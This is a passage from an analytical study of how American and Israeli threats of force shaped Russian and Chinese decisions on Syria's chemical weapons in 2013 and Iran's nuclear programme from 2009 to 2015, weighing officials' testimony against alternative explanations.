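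On this account, Assad agreed to give up his sarin because the United States threatened him and Russia offered an assurance that Washington could not give. Without a Russian protector, the American threat might have failed as earlier ones had. Russia had backed Assad since 2011, but he had kept his sarin when there was no American threat.

The diplomat's answer, "Nothing," seems to conflict with Knopf's claim that Russia promised Assad support. Both may be right. Russia was already arming Assad and vetoing resolutions against him, so he needed confidence that this support would continue more than he needed a new reward. Russia also sent more military equipment after the deal, regardless of what its diplomats had said in the corridor. However, Knopf is paraphrasing what Moscow "essentially" promised, and he cites no document or witness for it in the interview.

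Quillen's more general criticism is that a scholar with three conditions to choose from can nearly always find one that fits the outcome after the fact. More credibility can also weaken assurance, because a target that firmly expects an attack will not believe that compliance will prevent it. The criticism matters less for Syria in 2013, because all three conditions changed within the same few weeks and in the direction the theory requires. But because they changed together, the case cannot show which mattered most, or whether two would have been enough.

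### Whether the threat was already fading

By 9 September an attack looked less likely than it had two weeks earlier. The Nation's *Obama, Kerry Insist a Syria Attack Is Still Possible*, a commentary written soon after the deal, put the chance at "approximately zero". Britain had dropped out, American opinion had turned sharply against strikes, almost no other governments supported them, and Congress seemed about to refuse. White House officials were signalling that Obama could hardly go ahead if it did. If fear of an attack had been driving Moscow, it should have moved in late August. On this reading, Russia rescued Obama from a humiliating defeat, and its standing in the Middle East rose sharply as a result. A Washington Institute commentary recounts a similar version, in which Obama had never wanted to use force and welcomed the offer as a way out.

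Some testimony supports these doubts. Robert Ford, the American ambassador to Syria, found it curious that the threat had persuaded Russia, because he thought a strike was very unlikely. He had no reason to play down his own government's success. Topychkanov (2013), a non-proliferation specialist at Carnegie's Moscow centre, thought American intervention unlikely even if Syria rejected the terms, citing budget constraints, the losses in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the mood in Congress. Obama later said he was "very proud" of his decision not to strike (Singh, 2016, *Red Line Revisited*), while members of his administration were still crediting the threat with opening the way to diplomacy.

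The rescue theory does not easily explain why Russia would offer anything. If Moscow had been sure that Congress would refuse, it could have waited a few days, watched Obama lose the vote and left Assad with his sarin. Prestige is a possible motive, and Russian newspapers did celebrate the country as a peacemaker. But Russia had to put heavy pressure on an unwilling ally to gain it, at a time when Russian relations with Washington were poor.

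The offer makes more sense if Moscow still saw some risk. A vote in favour would have given Obama the political cover he lacked, and an attack would then have been very hard to stop. A Russian proposal made before the vote could persuade wavering members of Congress that they did not have to decide at all. Even if Congress had refused, a strike would still have been possible. Obama had claimed the authority to act alone, and in 2011 he had bombed Libya without a vote of Congress. *Fighting for Credibility* points out that he and his senior officials had also tied the strikes to American credibility in every press conference and congressional hearing. This made retreat more damaging for them, but a refusal would have let Obama retreat and blame Congress.

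Russia had reason to act even if it thought an attack unlikely. It was asking Assad to give up Syria's weapons, so Moscow itself would lose little, while an attack might have deprived it of an ally. If Moscow thought an attack ten times as bad as disarmament, any chance above one in ten would have justified the offer. The Nation's argument succeeds only if Russia thought the chance was close to zero, and American headlines are poor evidence of that. William Burns, then the deputy secretary of state, conceded that the handling of the red line had got "screwed up", but thought that it had still focused the Russians' attention because they saw how close Obama had come to using force. A commentary of 11 September in the New York Times' *Can Syria's Chemical Arsenal Be Destroyed?* (2013) described Putin as improvising to forestall American action, so the idea that he was still worried is not only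 hindsight.

Obama's decision to go to Congress may even have made the threat more useful, because it supplied the deadline that a compellent threat needs. In the last days of August there was no time to arrange the disarmament of a country at war. Obama's announcement allowed more time, and Moscow made its offer nine days later, before a vote that could have gone either way. Nobody seems to have planned this. Burns said that on the day Obama decided to go to Congress, there was no concrete idea of cooperating with Russia.

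### The talks that began before Ghouta

The United States and Russia had been discussing Syria's chemical weapons since late 2012, before the strike threat. They used a channel between the American National Security Council and its Russian counterpart, through which Thomas Donilon, Obama's national security adviser, had already been discussing other security matters. Teams of specialists met in Vienna, Budapest and Rome in the first half of 2013. The State Department's *Background Briefing in Geneva* (2013) reports about five meetings over the year before the deal.

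The Americans tried to build on the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States had helped Russia secure and destroy Soviet weapons since the early 1990s, at a cost of about $1 billion for the chemical weapons alone. Russia had announced in October 2012 that it would not renew the programme at home, where it disliked being cast as the junior partner, but the two governments had agreed earlier that they might do such work in other countries. Washington therefore sent people who had worked on Nunn-Lugar, and they asked their Russian counterparts to discuss hypothetically what the two governments would do if Syria let them help.

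The talks progressed slowly. The Russians came with prepared points, insisted that Syria had its weapons under control and dismissed the American intelligence as rumour. The Americans thought the Russians had an outdated idea of the stockpile's size. The teams first discussed what to do if chemicals turned up in Jordan or Turkey. They then moved on to "chaos" in Syria after the war, a word both sides could accept because it did not imply that Syria had lost its sovereignty. The Russians eventually agreed to use the American intelligence as the basis for discussion. One American was somewhat encouraged that the Russians kept sending large delegations.

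In early August 2013, about two weeks before the Ghouta attack, the American and Russian foreign and defence ministers met in Washington. According to a senior American official, Sergei Shoigu, the Russian defence minister, suggested that the two countries might remove Syria's arsenal together. No American strike was then in prospect. Shoigu made the remark in passing and had no developed proposal, but it shows that at least one member of the Russian government had already thought of the eventual solution.

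American officials disagree about how much the earlier talks contributed. Laura Holgate, who worked on weapons of mass destruction at the National Security Council, said that the talks had given the two governments a place to take the conversation after Ghouta. She thought there might still have been a deal without them, "though not within two weeks". Burns was more doubtful, and warned that people would link earlier conversations in hindsight, as if cooperation had been a prepared fallback. Others thought the talks had mainly helped by persuading sceptical Russians that chemical weapons could feasibly be destroyed in a country at war. Still others thought the talks had shown Moscow how seriously Washington took the weapons, which made the red line more believable. If so, the talks were partly a way of communicating the threat.

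Holgate was largely explaining the speed of the deal, while Burns was explaining how it came about. Jones said the American team went to Geneva with its information and preparation complete. An official at the State Department's briefing said that nobody arrived with a full plan, that the Russians had contributed two pages of useful ideas, and that officials had arranged the meeting in 24 hours. Both statements can be true if the American government had studied the technical problem for a year but given little thought to a diplomatic bargain.

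The results in Geneva are consistent with this. The two sides quickly agreed that Syria had about 1,000 metric tons of chemical agents and ingredients, and an American official said that their estimates had been close from the start. They had not discussed the sites in detail. The Americans believed there were at least 45, while the Russians would say only that there was more than one. Planning started from a list of tasks from the earlier talks, known as the "universal matrix", though it was too general to serve as a plan. A shared estimate of the stockpile mattered even more because, as the Arms Control Association noted, nobody had ever tried to secure and destroy a chemical arsenal during a war.

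### Testing the other explanations

Russia did not press Assad to disarm in the months before Ghouta, even though Syria already had chemical weapons, Western governments had accused it of using them, and the technical talks were under way throughout. A chemical attack near Aleppo in March 2013 led only to a United Nations investigation, which did not reach Syria until August. In June the French government said it was certain Assad's forces had used sarin, and the White House accused them too. Russia replied in July with a study that suggested the rebels were responsible. The attack on Ghouta on 21 August was much larger, and the United States then threatened to bomb. It is therefore hard to attribute Russia's later cooperation to non-proliferation or the talks alone, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the threat from the shock of Ghouta.

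Russia's conduct suggests that it did not move out of anger at Assad over the Ghouta attack. Moscow went on blaming the rebels, and in Geneva it resisted American wording on penalties under Chapter VII. It would have had little reason to do either if it had wanted to punish Assad. Burns thought that the Russians knew what had happened at Ghouta and that it had crossed a line even for hardened members of their services. Several other Americans had the same impression, but no Russian official confirmed it. The attack may have mattered more by isolating Syria than by angering Russia, since one American official thought that Russia would have been isolated too if it had refused to help.

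There is better evidence that Russia was concerned about the weapons themselves. Russian officials had worried since 2012 that terrorists might obtain them, although they said publicly that the danger was under control. Russia also kept working on their removal well into 2014, when the danger of a strike had largely passed and its relations with the West were collapsing over Ukraine. A government that wanted only to prevent a strike might have lost interest sooner, though Russia could also have feared that failure would revive the threat. Russian officials said that a strike would not remove Syria's chemical weapons but could weaken the government's control over them, so the threat to bomb Syria made an existing worry more urgent. This is probably why Moscow found disarmament, rather than some other concession, an acceptable way to prevent the attack.

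There is little sign that the United States offered Russia a concession on another issue in return. In August Obama had cancelled a summit with Putin, partly because Russia had sheltered Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence secrets. Some Russians hoped that cooperation would improve relations, but Notte treats coercion as the main reason Russia moved and this hope as a supporting one, along with status and the prospect of new peace talks on Syria.

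Russia's wish to keep decisions in the Security Council is harder to dismiss as a motive, though it too depended on the American threat. Ivanov's article was as much about precedent as about Syria. Topychkanov said the operation would have to take place under United Nations auspices, and Russia worked hard to get an international mission with Syria's formal consent.

The threat best explains why Russia acted in September and not in June, and why it forced an unwelcome demand on Assad. On the available evidence, the threat was probably necessary. But neither the threat nor fear of a second Libya explains how the two governments could agree on the size of a secret arsenal within three days, or why they believed it could be destroyed during a civil war. The agreement and that confidence depended on the year of technical talks and the experience of dismantling Russia's own weapons. The threat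 also did not guarantee Assad's consent. The commentary in the New York Times warned against imagining that Putin had "magical influence" over him, and Moallem's trips to the corridor suggest that Moscow had to work to get his consent.

China played only a small part. It did not join the technical talks or the Geneva negotiations, and it lacked Russia's influence over Assad. By the time the Security Council voted on Resolution 2118, Russia and the United States had settled the main terms and Syria had accepted disarmament, so China could approve the resolution without abandoning Russia, overriding Syria or authorizing force. China may have just followed Russia, and its vote is very weak evidence about whether an American threat can change China's position.

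## Iran from 2009 to 2015: how Israeli and American threats reached Russia and China

Before the vote on Resolution 1929 in June 2010, American officials tried to influence China by warning that Israel might attack Iran. They also hinted to Russia that the United States might attack. Israel's more alarming threats in 2011 and 2012 worked less directly. They frightened the American government, which pressed other governments to cut Iran's oil trade and banking links and began secret talks with Iran.

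### The warning to Beijing

In September 2009 Iran admitted that it was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. It had hidden the plant from inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States wanted new sanctions if Iran refused an offer to swap most of its enriched uranium for reactor fuel. China opposed sanctions. Its state companies had promised to invest $120 billion in Iranian energy, and Iran was one of its three largest oil suppliers.

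About two weeks before Obama visited China that November, he sent Dennis Ross and Jeffrey Bader of the National Security Council to Beijing. According to a senior American official cited in *China's backing on Iran followed dire predictions*, a Washington Post report (Pomfret and Warrick, 2009), they told the Chinese that Israel saw Iran's programme as a threat to its existence, and that "countries that have an existential issue don't listen to other countries". The official said this implied that Israel might bomb Iran, and that the resulting crisis in the Persian Gulf would disrupt the oil that China's economy needed.

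Ross and Bader also argued that if Iran kept moving towards a bomb, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Egypt might start nuclear programmes of their own, and eventually Japan might too. This argument did not depend on an Israeli attack, so even if the visit changed Chinese minds, the threat of force may not have been the reason.

With the remark about countries that do not listen, Ross and Bader were telling the Chinese that Washington might not be able to restrain Israel. Some in Beijing believed it would. The International Crisis Group (2010), in *The Iran Nuclear Issue*, described two schools of thought there. One worried that the dispute could escalate and wanted China to mediate. The other, backed by the state oil companies, expected the United States to prevent any military confrontation. If that was right, China could ignore Israel and leave Washington to restrain it.

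The United States could pass on Israel's threat without making one itself, and it would not look weak if no attack followed. But the Chinese had reason to discount the warning, since the envoys wanted China's help and Israel's recent conduct did not suggest an early strike. In 2008 President Bush had reportedly refused an Israeli request for approval to attack. In 2009 Israel's foreign minister, Avigdor Lieberman, said that Israel would not attack Iran even if sanctions failed.

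On 27 November the IAEA's governing board adopted a resolution that criticized Iran's secrecy and demanded a halt to construction at Fordow. China and Russia voted for it, making it the first such resolution since 2006 to have both countries' support. Pomfret and Warrick wrote that with China's support for the text, the White House "got its answer". In a shorter edition of the same report, *China toughening stance on Iran*, they more cautiously called China's precise response unknown. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Bader had told reporters during Obama's visit that the Chinese had given no answer that day. In December PBS (2009) wrote that China "seems unmoved".

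The vote is weak evidence that the warning worked. The resolution contained no sanctions, so it did little harm to either China or Iran. Crisis Group also gives other reasons for the vote. Fordow had surprised Chinese diplomats and left them without a good defence of Iran, Russia had moved towards the Western position, and Obama had personally asked President Hu Jintao for support.

China's later conduct suggests that the warning had not frightened it much. It held the presidency of the Security Council in January 2010 and said it would not support sanctions for the time being. When senior officials of the P5+1 met that month to discuss Iran, China sent a mid-level diplomat, which forced the others to postpone serious talks on sanctions. Crisis Group interviewed officials and analysts in Beijing in the months after the Ross–Bader visit and found that China was still unconvinced that a military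 confrontation was imminent.

Israel sent its own delegation at the end of February, led by Moshe Yaalon, a deputy prime minister, and Stanley Fischer, the governor of the central bank. Ravid (2010) reported in Haaretz that they had coordinated the trip with Washington and shown Israel's intelligence on Iran to the Chinese. Ehud Barak, the defence minister, played down the visit, saying that Israel's influence was limited and that the mission was "just about information", according to Israel National News.

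An Israeli official later gave the New York Times a different account, which the news agency JTA reprinted. He said the delegation's main purpose had been to explain what an Israeli strike would do to China's economy. The Chinese did not seem surprised by the intelligence, he said, but they "really sat up in their chairs" when they heard about the oil. Another official told Reuters that Beijing had been willing to listen, and International Business Times' *Israel says China attentive to Iran sanctions plea* reported Israeli optimism that China would not use its veto. *Israel seeks China's support over Iran* (Li, Cheng and Tan, 2010) reported that Chinese experts had predicted before the delegation arrived that it would not change Beijing's position.

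The Israeli officials had an interest in making the threat look effective. Years later Daniel Shapiro, the American ambassador to Israel from 2011, also said that the Chinese "would sit up in their chairs" at the mention of an Israeli strike. His wording is so similar that he may have been repeating the same anecdote.

### Why China voted for sanctions

In February 2010 Crisis Group predicted that China would delay and try to weaken a sanctions resolution, but would not block it if the rest of the Council was in favour. It thought Russia's decision would matter most, because China dislikes being isolated and had cast only six vetoes since 1971. William Burns also considered Russia "essential to moving the Chinese". The China Research Center's *China and the Iran Nuclear Question* had also expected China to weaken sanctions rather than block them. China did roughly this in the following months.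 Crisis Group made its forecast while reporting that China did not expect a war soon, so the vote can be explained without the Israeli threat.

China's relations with the United States also mattered. A Chinese policy analyst told Crisis Group that Beijing had not traditionally worried about proliferation, but now worried about its effect on those relations. China could also bargain with its support on Iran. When Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan in early 2010, Beijing threatened to cooperate less on "key international issues", possibly to get more in return for that support.

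Oil was an inducement as well as the subject of the threat. In October 2009 China accepted an American-brokered arrangement to import between 150,000 and 200,000 barrels a day from the United Arab Emirates, up from 50,000. Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia also agreed to send more. Iran's share of Chinese oil imports fell from about 16 per cent in early 2009 to 6.3 per cent in January 2010, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Hobson's Choice*, perhaps because Chinese buyers expected sanctions.

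Buying from Iran's neighbours made sanctions on Iran less harmful to China, but a war would still have endangered shipments from the whole Gulf. In 2010, China therefore had less to lose by agreeing to sanctions than a year earlier, but about as much to lose from an Israeli attack. This could have made it more willing to agree to sanctions even if it thought an attack was no more likely than before. However, there is no evidence that Chinese leaders reasoned this way, and the final resolution largely spared China's energy business anyway.

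### What changed Russia's position

Russia had resisted new sanctions for most of 2009. Its officials thought that Iran lacked the expertise to build a bomb soon and doubted that sanctions did much good. Notte argues that they changed their minds mainly because of Iran's conduct.

Obama told Medvedev about the Fordow enrichment plant in New York in September 2009, shortly before its existence became public. American intelligence had known about it for years, but the Russians had not. American officials remembered the Russians as shocked and angry, and one senior Russian said, "This is bad." Lavrov complained that some Western governments had known about the plant and that Iran had not told Russia.

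In November 2009 Iran rejected the terms of a fuel swap that Russia had helped to design. Iran would have sent 70 to 80 per cent of its low-enriched uranium to Russia, which would have enriched it to just under 20 per cent. France would then have made it into fuel for a Tehran research reactor that produced medical isotopes. Robert Einhorn, who had presented the idea in Moscow in August 2009, said that the Russians "immediately liked it", partly because it did not require Iran to stop enriching. In February 2010 Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to the higher level itself, and Lavrov warned that the Security Council might have to take up the matter again.

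Iran told the IAEA that it had built Fordow as a reserve site because of growing threats of attack. This was a convenient excuse for its secrecy, but hiding a plant inside a mountain is also a sensible precaution against bombing. If the explanation was partly true, the threats helped produce the concealment that turned Russia against Iran, an effect that the people making them could not have planned.

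American negotiators used the military option more deliberately. Celeste Wallander said that American officials neither ruled out an attack nor directly threatened one when talking to the Russians. She thought this made Moscow more willing to consider a diplomatic path that included sanctions. Richard Nephew, who helped draft Resolution 1929, said the Americans kept repeating that diplomacy needed real pressure, and that if it failed "we will have to go down the military path".

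Russian leaders feared an attack. In September 2009 Medvedev called it "the worst thing that can be imagined" and predicted refugees, Iranian revenge on Israel and other countries, and unforeseeable consequences for the region. Russian officials also thought that bombing Iran would strengthen its hardliners and make it more determined to get a nuclear weapon. However, Medvedev said in the same interview that Shimon Peres, Israel's president, had assured him that Israel did not intend to strike. The Israeli government promptly contradicted this.

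Notte concludes that fear of escalation was an important reason for Russia's vote but not a sufficient one. The record under George W. Bush supports her. Russia was more afraid of an American attack during his second term than under Obama, who had offered Iran talks. Yet the Council's three rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2008 were milder than Resolution 1929, which Russia accepted under Obama. The comparison is imperfect because sanctions tend to build on earlier ones and Russia's relations with Washington were worse under Bush, but it suggests that fear of an attack was not the main cause.

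The events of May 2010 also fit that explanation poorly. Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to agree to send 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium to Turkey, under terms that resembled the original swap. If Russia and China had mainly wanted to calm the dispute and deprive Israel of a reason to attack, they could have used this offer to delay the vote, but they went ahead with sanctions. Iran had by then produced much more uranium, so the exchange would have left it with roughly half its stock, and it intended to keep enriching to the higher level. Those shortcomings would matter more to governments concerned about the programme or tired of Iran's delays than to governments looking for any way to avoid a war.

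The wording of Resolution 1929 suggests some concern about the use of force. The Council used only the non-military measures of Article 41 and stated in the preamble that nothing in the text compelled states to use or threaten force. The earlier rounds of sanctions had also used Article 41, so the wording was more a standing Russian and Chinese precaution than a response to a new danger.

### The threat of American sanctions

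Russia also had to consider what the United States might do alone, short of military force. Congress was preparing a law to punish foreign companies that did business with Iran's energy sector. Nephew said that Russia did not want the American legislation to pass before the Security Council acted, or to appear to have compelled that action. Wallander thought this was typical. When Washington has other options, she said, the Russians are willing to work through the United Nations "because they can then shape the contents".

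This is the outside option from Voeten's model, with economic sanctions in place of an intervention. Russia could limit a resolution to nuclear and missile work, and protect some of its trade with Iran, by voting for it. Refusing would have left the whole matter to Congress. This motive fits Russia's wish to keep decisions in the Security Council. That wish also explains Russia's reaction when Congress passed the law anyway, a few weeks after the Council's vote. The Russian Foreign Ministry had already called it unacceptable for states to place themselves "above the Security Council" by imposing harsher sanctions of their own.

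This weakens the case that military threats in particular drive great-power agreement. Economic sanctions were more believable than an attack because they demanded less of the United States and the American legislation was already under way. A threat to act alone can therefore influence a state with a veto even when the threatened action is not military. But Russia's efforts gained it only limited control, because Congress did not accept the resolution as a substitute for its own law.

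The "reset" in American-Russian relations also helped. On 17 September 2009 Obama dropped Bush's plan for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. Crisis Group dates the change in Moscow's position to about a week later, and says the new position became firmer after the announcement about Fordow. The two events were too close together to tell from their timing which mattered more. The United States had always said that the missile defences were aimed at Iran, so Russia could hope that removing the Iranian danger would also remove the defences. Notte gives such hopes more weight in the 2010 vote than in her other cases.

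The discovery of Fordow and Iran's handling of the fuel swap best explain why Russia moved when it did. The threat of military force probably made sanctions look safer to people who were already losing patience, but it was never as immediate as the American threat to Syria in 2013, when Moscow had days or weeks to prevent an attack on an ally. Russia might well have voted for some version of Resolution 1929 without the threat of force against Iran.

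### Israel's war scare of 2011 and 2012

Until the autumn of 2011, Israel had generally presented Iran as a problem for the whole world and coordinated its policy with Washington. Sobelman (2018) interviewed Israeli and American officials for *Restraining an Ally*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, and concludes that Netanyahu and Barak then deliberately led the United States to think that an Israeli attack could be imminent.

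The Israeli threat gained a deadline because Iran was moving enrichment into Fordow, which Israel's bombs might not be able to destroy. In November 2011 Barak said that the programme would enter a "zone of immunity" from Israeli attack in less than a year, probably in about nine months. The United States could wait longer because it had heavier bombs and the aircraft to carry them. Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", while the United States could deliver "the knockout punch". If Israel waited beyond 2012, it would have to rely on an American president to act.

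Israel signalled its intentions through preparations that American intelligence could observe. In 2011 Netanyahu ordered the army and the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, to be ready to attack within 15 days. American agencies saw Israeli pilots on alert and reportedly detected Israeli aircraft entering Iranian airspace, apparently to test its defences. Washington sent a second aircraft carrier to the region.

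Israel also stopped promising to warn the United States before an attack. When Panetta visited in October 2011 and asked for notice, the Israelis refused. In January 2012 Barak called off a joint military exercise and turned down a request for two weeks' warning, although he promised enough notice to protect American soldiers. The following month Panetta spoke of a "strong likelihood" that Israel would strike before June.

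American officials feared that an Israeli attack would draw the United States into a war. Iran might retaliate against American ships and bases, and Obama was running for re-election with troops still in Afghanistan. Gary Samore, who advised Obama on nuclear weapons, said that stopping Israel had in some ways become a more immediate objective than stopping Iran. Washington sent a senior official to Israel every two or three weeks, on the theory that Israel would not attack while one was there or about to arrive.

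### Whether Israel was bluffing

Even Israeli officials disagreed about whether the threat was real. Netanyahu and Barak told very few people what they intended and made cabinet ministers sign an extra secrecy agreement. Yaakov Amidror, the national security adviser, believed they were serious. Tamir Pardo, the head of the Mossad, had doubts all along and wondered whether Netanyahu was signalling to the Americans "to do something", but he thought a prime minister could not order military preparations merely as a drill.

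Barak's own statements do not settle whether Israel would have attacked. He told Sobelman that people believed in the threat because "it was all real, which doesn't necessarily mean that we would have done it." In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, he said that he and Netanyahu had wanted to attack, but that in 2010 the army chief had not confirmed that the military was capable of it, and in 2011 two ministers had withdrawn their support. He also recalled that in the summer of 2012 a confidant of Netanyahu had asked him about striking two weeks before the American election, when Obama would have felt compelled to support Israel or at least not to criticize it. These accounts call for some caution because they make Barak look resolute and blame others for inaction.

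Netanyahu later attributed Iran's economic isolation to Israel's "projection of genuine resolve". The threat could have had the same effect even if he had been bluffing. A senior Israeli military analyst revealed that Israel had staged some of the alerts to make the Americans and Europeans increase their pressure on Iran. Israel's security chiefs also opposed attacking alone, which would have made it politically difficult to order such an attack.

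Most likely, Israel built a real capability, at least one of its two leaders seriously considered using it, and both knew that the preparations would influence Washington in any case. The United States did not have to decide whether they were bluffing, because an attack would have been so damaging that even a moderate risk justified a response. Shapiro thought Israel could have attacked with no more than an hour or two of notice. Barak said that if nobody could tell the Americans it was a bluff, they had to assume it was real.

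The scare faded in September 2012. Barak privately told Rahm Emanuel, a confidant of Obama's, that he no longer favoured a strike. In his speech to the United Nations at the end of the month, Netanyahu drew his red line but said that Iran would not reach the critical stage until the following spring or summer.

### The effect on sanctions

At the end of 2011 the US Congress passed much harsher sanctions, targeting Iran's central bank and oil sector, with unanimous support in the Senate. The Treasury had wanted to keep such measures in reserve because they might push up oil prices and upset allies. The European Union then imposed an oil embargo, and in March 2012 SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, disconnected Iranian banks. According to Sobelman, Iranian crude exports fell by 60 per cent as a result.

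Burns believed that Obama would have imposed the sanctions eventually, but that without the Israeli campaign it might have taken "another year or so". Ross wrote that Obama wanted to forestall an Israeli attack by showing that he could put meaningful pressure on Iran. Shapiro agreed that Israel had pushed the administration to go "farther, faster". All three served under Obama and had little reason to flatter Netanyahu, with whom the president was on poor terms.

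Some of that influence came from Israel's direct lobbying of Congress rather than from its threat to attack, and many members needed little persuasion. Senator Robert Menendez, one of the main sponsors, argued that Iran might be only a year from a weapon and that sanctions had to start working before then. In November 2011 the IAEA had also published its most detailed account yet of suspected Iranian research on nuclear weapons. Congress might therefore have acted at about the same time even if Israel had made no military preparations.

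Burns said that American officials then used the Israeli threat with the Russians, the Chinese, the Europeans and the Indians, mainly to persuade them to buy less Iranian oil, and that most went along "quite grudgingly". Shapiro described the pitch as a warning about what "these crazy Israelis" might do if the sanctions did not hold. He thought it had definitely affected the Chinese.

China did reduce its purchases, but American law also gave it a strong financial reason to do so. Under the law, foreign banks could lose access to the American financial system if they handled certain oil payments to Iran's central bank. The law exempted countries that had significantly reduced their imports, and Washington granted China an exemption in June 2012. American officials had threatened Chinese banks and warned of a war in the same conversations, so we cannot use their recollections to separate the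 effects of the two.

The fear of an Israeli attack changed little in the Security Council. After Resolution 1929 the Council adopted no further round of sanctions on Iran, even in the months of 2012 when Panetta thought an attack likely. Russia and China criticized the American and European measures as unilateral. If the prospect of an attack had been enough to win their support for tougher United Nations sanctions, they should have agreed to them then. They had agreed to sanctions in 2010, when Israel was much less threatening but Iran had just deceived and rebuffed them. Russia and China may have had no reason in 2012 to vote for sanctions that the West was already imposing. In that case, Washington's ability to act without them had made their votes less important instead of winning them.

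### From secret talks to the agreements of 2013 and 2015

The P5+1 met Iran in Istanbul, Baghdad and Moscow between April and June 2012, when the Israeli threat was near its height and sanctions were tightening. The six powers asked Iran to stop enriching uranium to 20 per cent, send its stockpile of that uranium abroad and close Fordow. They offered little relief from sanctions in return, and the talks failed.

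Netanyahu's red line may have had some direct effect on Iran. He had drawn it at about 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, roughly enough for one bomb if enriched further. IAEA reports show that Iran's stock stayed below that level until the interim agreement of November 2013, because Iran kept converting some of the uranium into a form for reactor fuel. It had started converting it before Netanyahu's speech, so it may have wanted the fuel anyway. If the red line did influence Iran, it worked as deterrence, since Iran stayed just short of the line while it went on installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

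American and Iranian officials first met secretly in Oman in July 2012, during the war scare, and opened a regular channel in March 2013. Burns, who led the American side with Hillary Clinton's adviser Jake Sullivan, said that the Israeli preparations had "accelerated the interest of the administration" in diplomacy because war seemed to be getting closer. Meir Dagan, a former head of the Mossad, said that Netanyahu's signals had led the United States to seek an agreement. Dagan had publicly opposed an attack and may have been glad to say that the policy had backfired. But Burns had no such motive, and Panetta's recollection was similar.

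Obama already favored talks with Iran before the war scare, which added urgency on the American side. In the first months of his presidency, he had written to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to propose direct negotiations, but Khamenei did not answer that letter. Oman had also been trying to arrange contacts for some time.

The most important change in the terms came in March 2013, when Burns told the Iranians in Oman that the United States would consider accepting limited enrichment in Iran if Iran agreed to strict and lasting constraints. The Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, and Iran had refused through four rounds of sanctions. Meanwhile, it had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to many thousands, and it would have about 19,000 by the end of 2013. An agreement that removed all of them was no longer realistic. Iran could also act alone, by continuing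 to build centrifuges, and this improved the terms it was offered.

Little progress followed for several months. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator who had promised to improve the economy and ease the country's isolation. The secret talks then moved quickly. Obama and Rouhani spoke by telephone on 27 September, and on 24 November Iran and the P5+1 signed an interim agreement in Geneva. Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5 per cent and to dilute or convert its 20 per cent uranium, in return for limited relief from sanctions. The agreement also provided for some Iranian enrichment under a final settlement. That settlement, completed in July 2015, limited Iran to 3.67 per cent enrichment and a stock of 300 kilograms of enriched uranium for 15 years, and it lifted most of the nuclear sanctions.

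The Israeli threat plausibly contributed to these agreements by bringing forward sanctions, which damaged Iran's economy and led voters to choose a candidate who promised relief. But each step weakens the connection. By Burns's estimate, Israel probably brought the sanctions forward by about a year. Mismanagement had also hurt the economy, and Iranians had other reasons to vote for Rouhani. Khamenei had allowed the secret talks to begin before the election, so Rouhani's victory does not explain why they began, though it helps explain why they succeeded.

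Fear of an imminent attack does not explain well why Iran signed the interim agreement in November 2013. Iran had conceded little in the first half of 2012, when an attack seemed most likely, and it signed 14 months after Netanyahu had postponed his deadline. American threats had not become more frightening in the meantime. Obama had told an interviewer in March 2012 that he did not bluff, and the Pentagon had improved its largest bunker-piercing bomb. But only ten weeks before Iran signed, Obama had accepted a deal in Syria instead of striking, which many critics thought had damaged his credibility.

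Sanctions had been in force for more than a year by then, and the American offer had changed. The new offer was probably necessary, since Iran had never accepted a permanent end to enrichment under any level of pressure. It was not enough by itself, because the talks had achieved little between March and June. The possibility of war still mattered in the background, as both governments knew that war might follow if negotiations collapsed. In 2015 Obama defended the agreement in the United States by arguing that the alternative was some form of war.

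Netanyahu called the outcome a "historic mistake". He had wanted the United States to threaten Iran more credibly and to end Iranian enrichment. But Israel could not control how the negotiating powers it alarmed would try to reduce the danger, and his campaign had helped push the United States into a negotiation that permitted enrichment.

Russia and China had to give up little of their earlier position to support the agreements of 2013 and 2015. Both had long said that Iran was entitled to peaceful nuclear energy under inspection. Moscow had liked the 2009 fuel swap because it let Iran continue enriching, and Crisis Group recorded in 2010 that China defended Iran's right to enrich. The main obstacle to agreement among the powers had been the Western demand that Iran stop enriching, which Washington dropped. To the extent that Israel's threats helped bring the great powers together in those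 years, they did so mostly by changing American policy.

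## What Russia and China obtained in return, and how well the agreements held

In return for their votes on Iran in 2010 and Syria in 2013, Russia and China obtained resolutions without any wording that could later serve as permission for an attack. Russia also protected its business in Iran and its ally's government in Syria.

### The bargaining over Resolution 1929

Susan Rice, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had instructions to get the toughest sanctions she could. If she had to choose, she was to cover more sectors of Iran's economy, even with weaker measures in each, because mentioning a sector in a UN resolution would give Washington a "hook" for harsher sanctions of its own. Russia wanted measures tied closely to nuclear and missile work. A former State Department official called the bill pending in Congress "the elephant in the room" and thought the Russians conceded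 less in the Security Council because of it.

China had the larger stake in Iranian oil and gas, but neither it nor Russia would accept energy sanctions. The Americans could get only a line in the preamble acknowledging a "potential connection" between Iran's energy revenues and the funding of its nuclear work. In the UN Security Council's record of the vote, *Non-proliferation* (2010), Rice could say only that the resolution "highlights the potential links". The line imposed no obligations, but it gave her the basis she had wanted for further action. The exemption was worth less to Russia than it seemed, since American sanctions had already led the Russian oil company Lukoil to abandon a project in Iran that March.

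Russia would not negotiate over the use of force. A draft before the UN Security Council (2010) in May already cited Article 41 and included the preamble's disclaimer about the use or threat of force. Paragraph 37 of the final text added that the Council would adopt more measures under Article 41 if Iran still refused to comply, and that these would need "further decisions". An attacker therefore could not claim the resolution as its authority, as the United States and Britain had done with earlier resolutions when they invaded Iraq, though nothing in these provisions forbade an attack on Iran. Washington gave up little by agreeing to them, because it was not asking the Council for permission to bomb Iran.

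The two sides also haggled over whom to punish. American negotiators offered long lists of targets, and the Russians crossed out any with links to Russia. One American summed up the Russian message as "we will not pay a price". By Crail's count, the final blacklist had 40 organizations and one person, the head of a nuclear centre in Isfahan. Many of the organizations were already under American sanctions.

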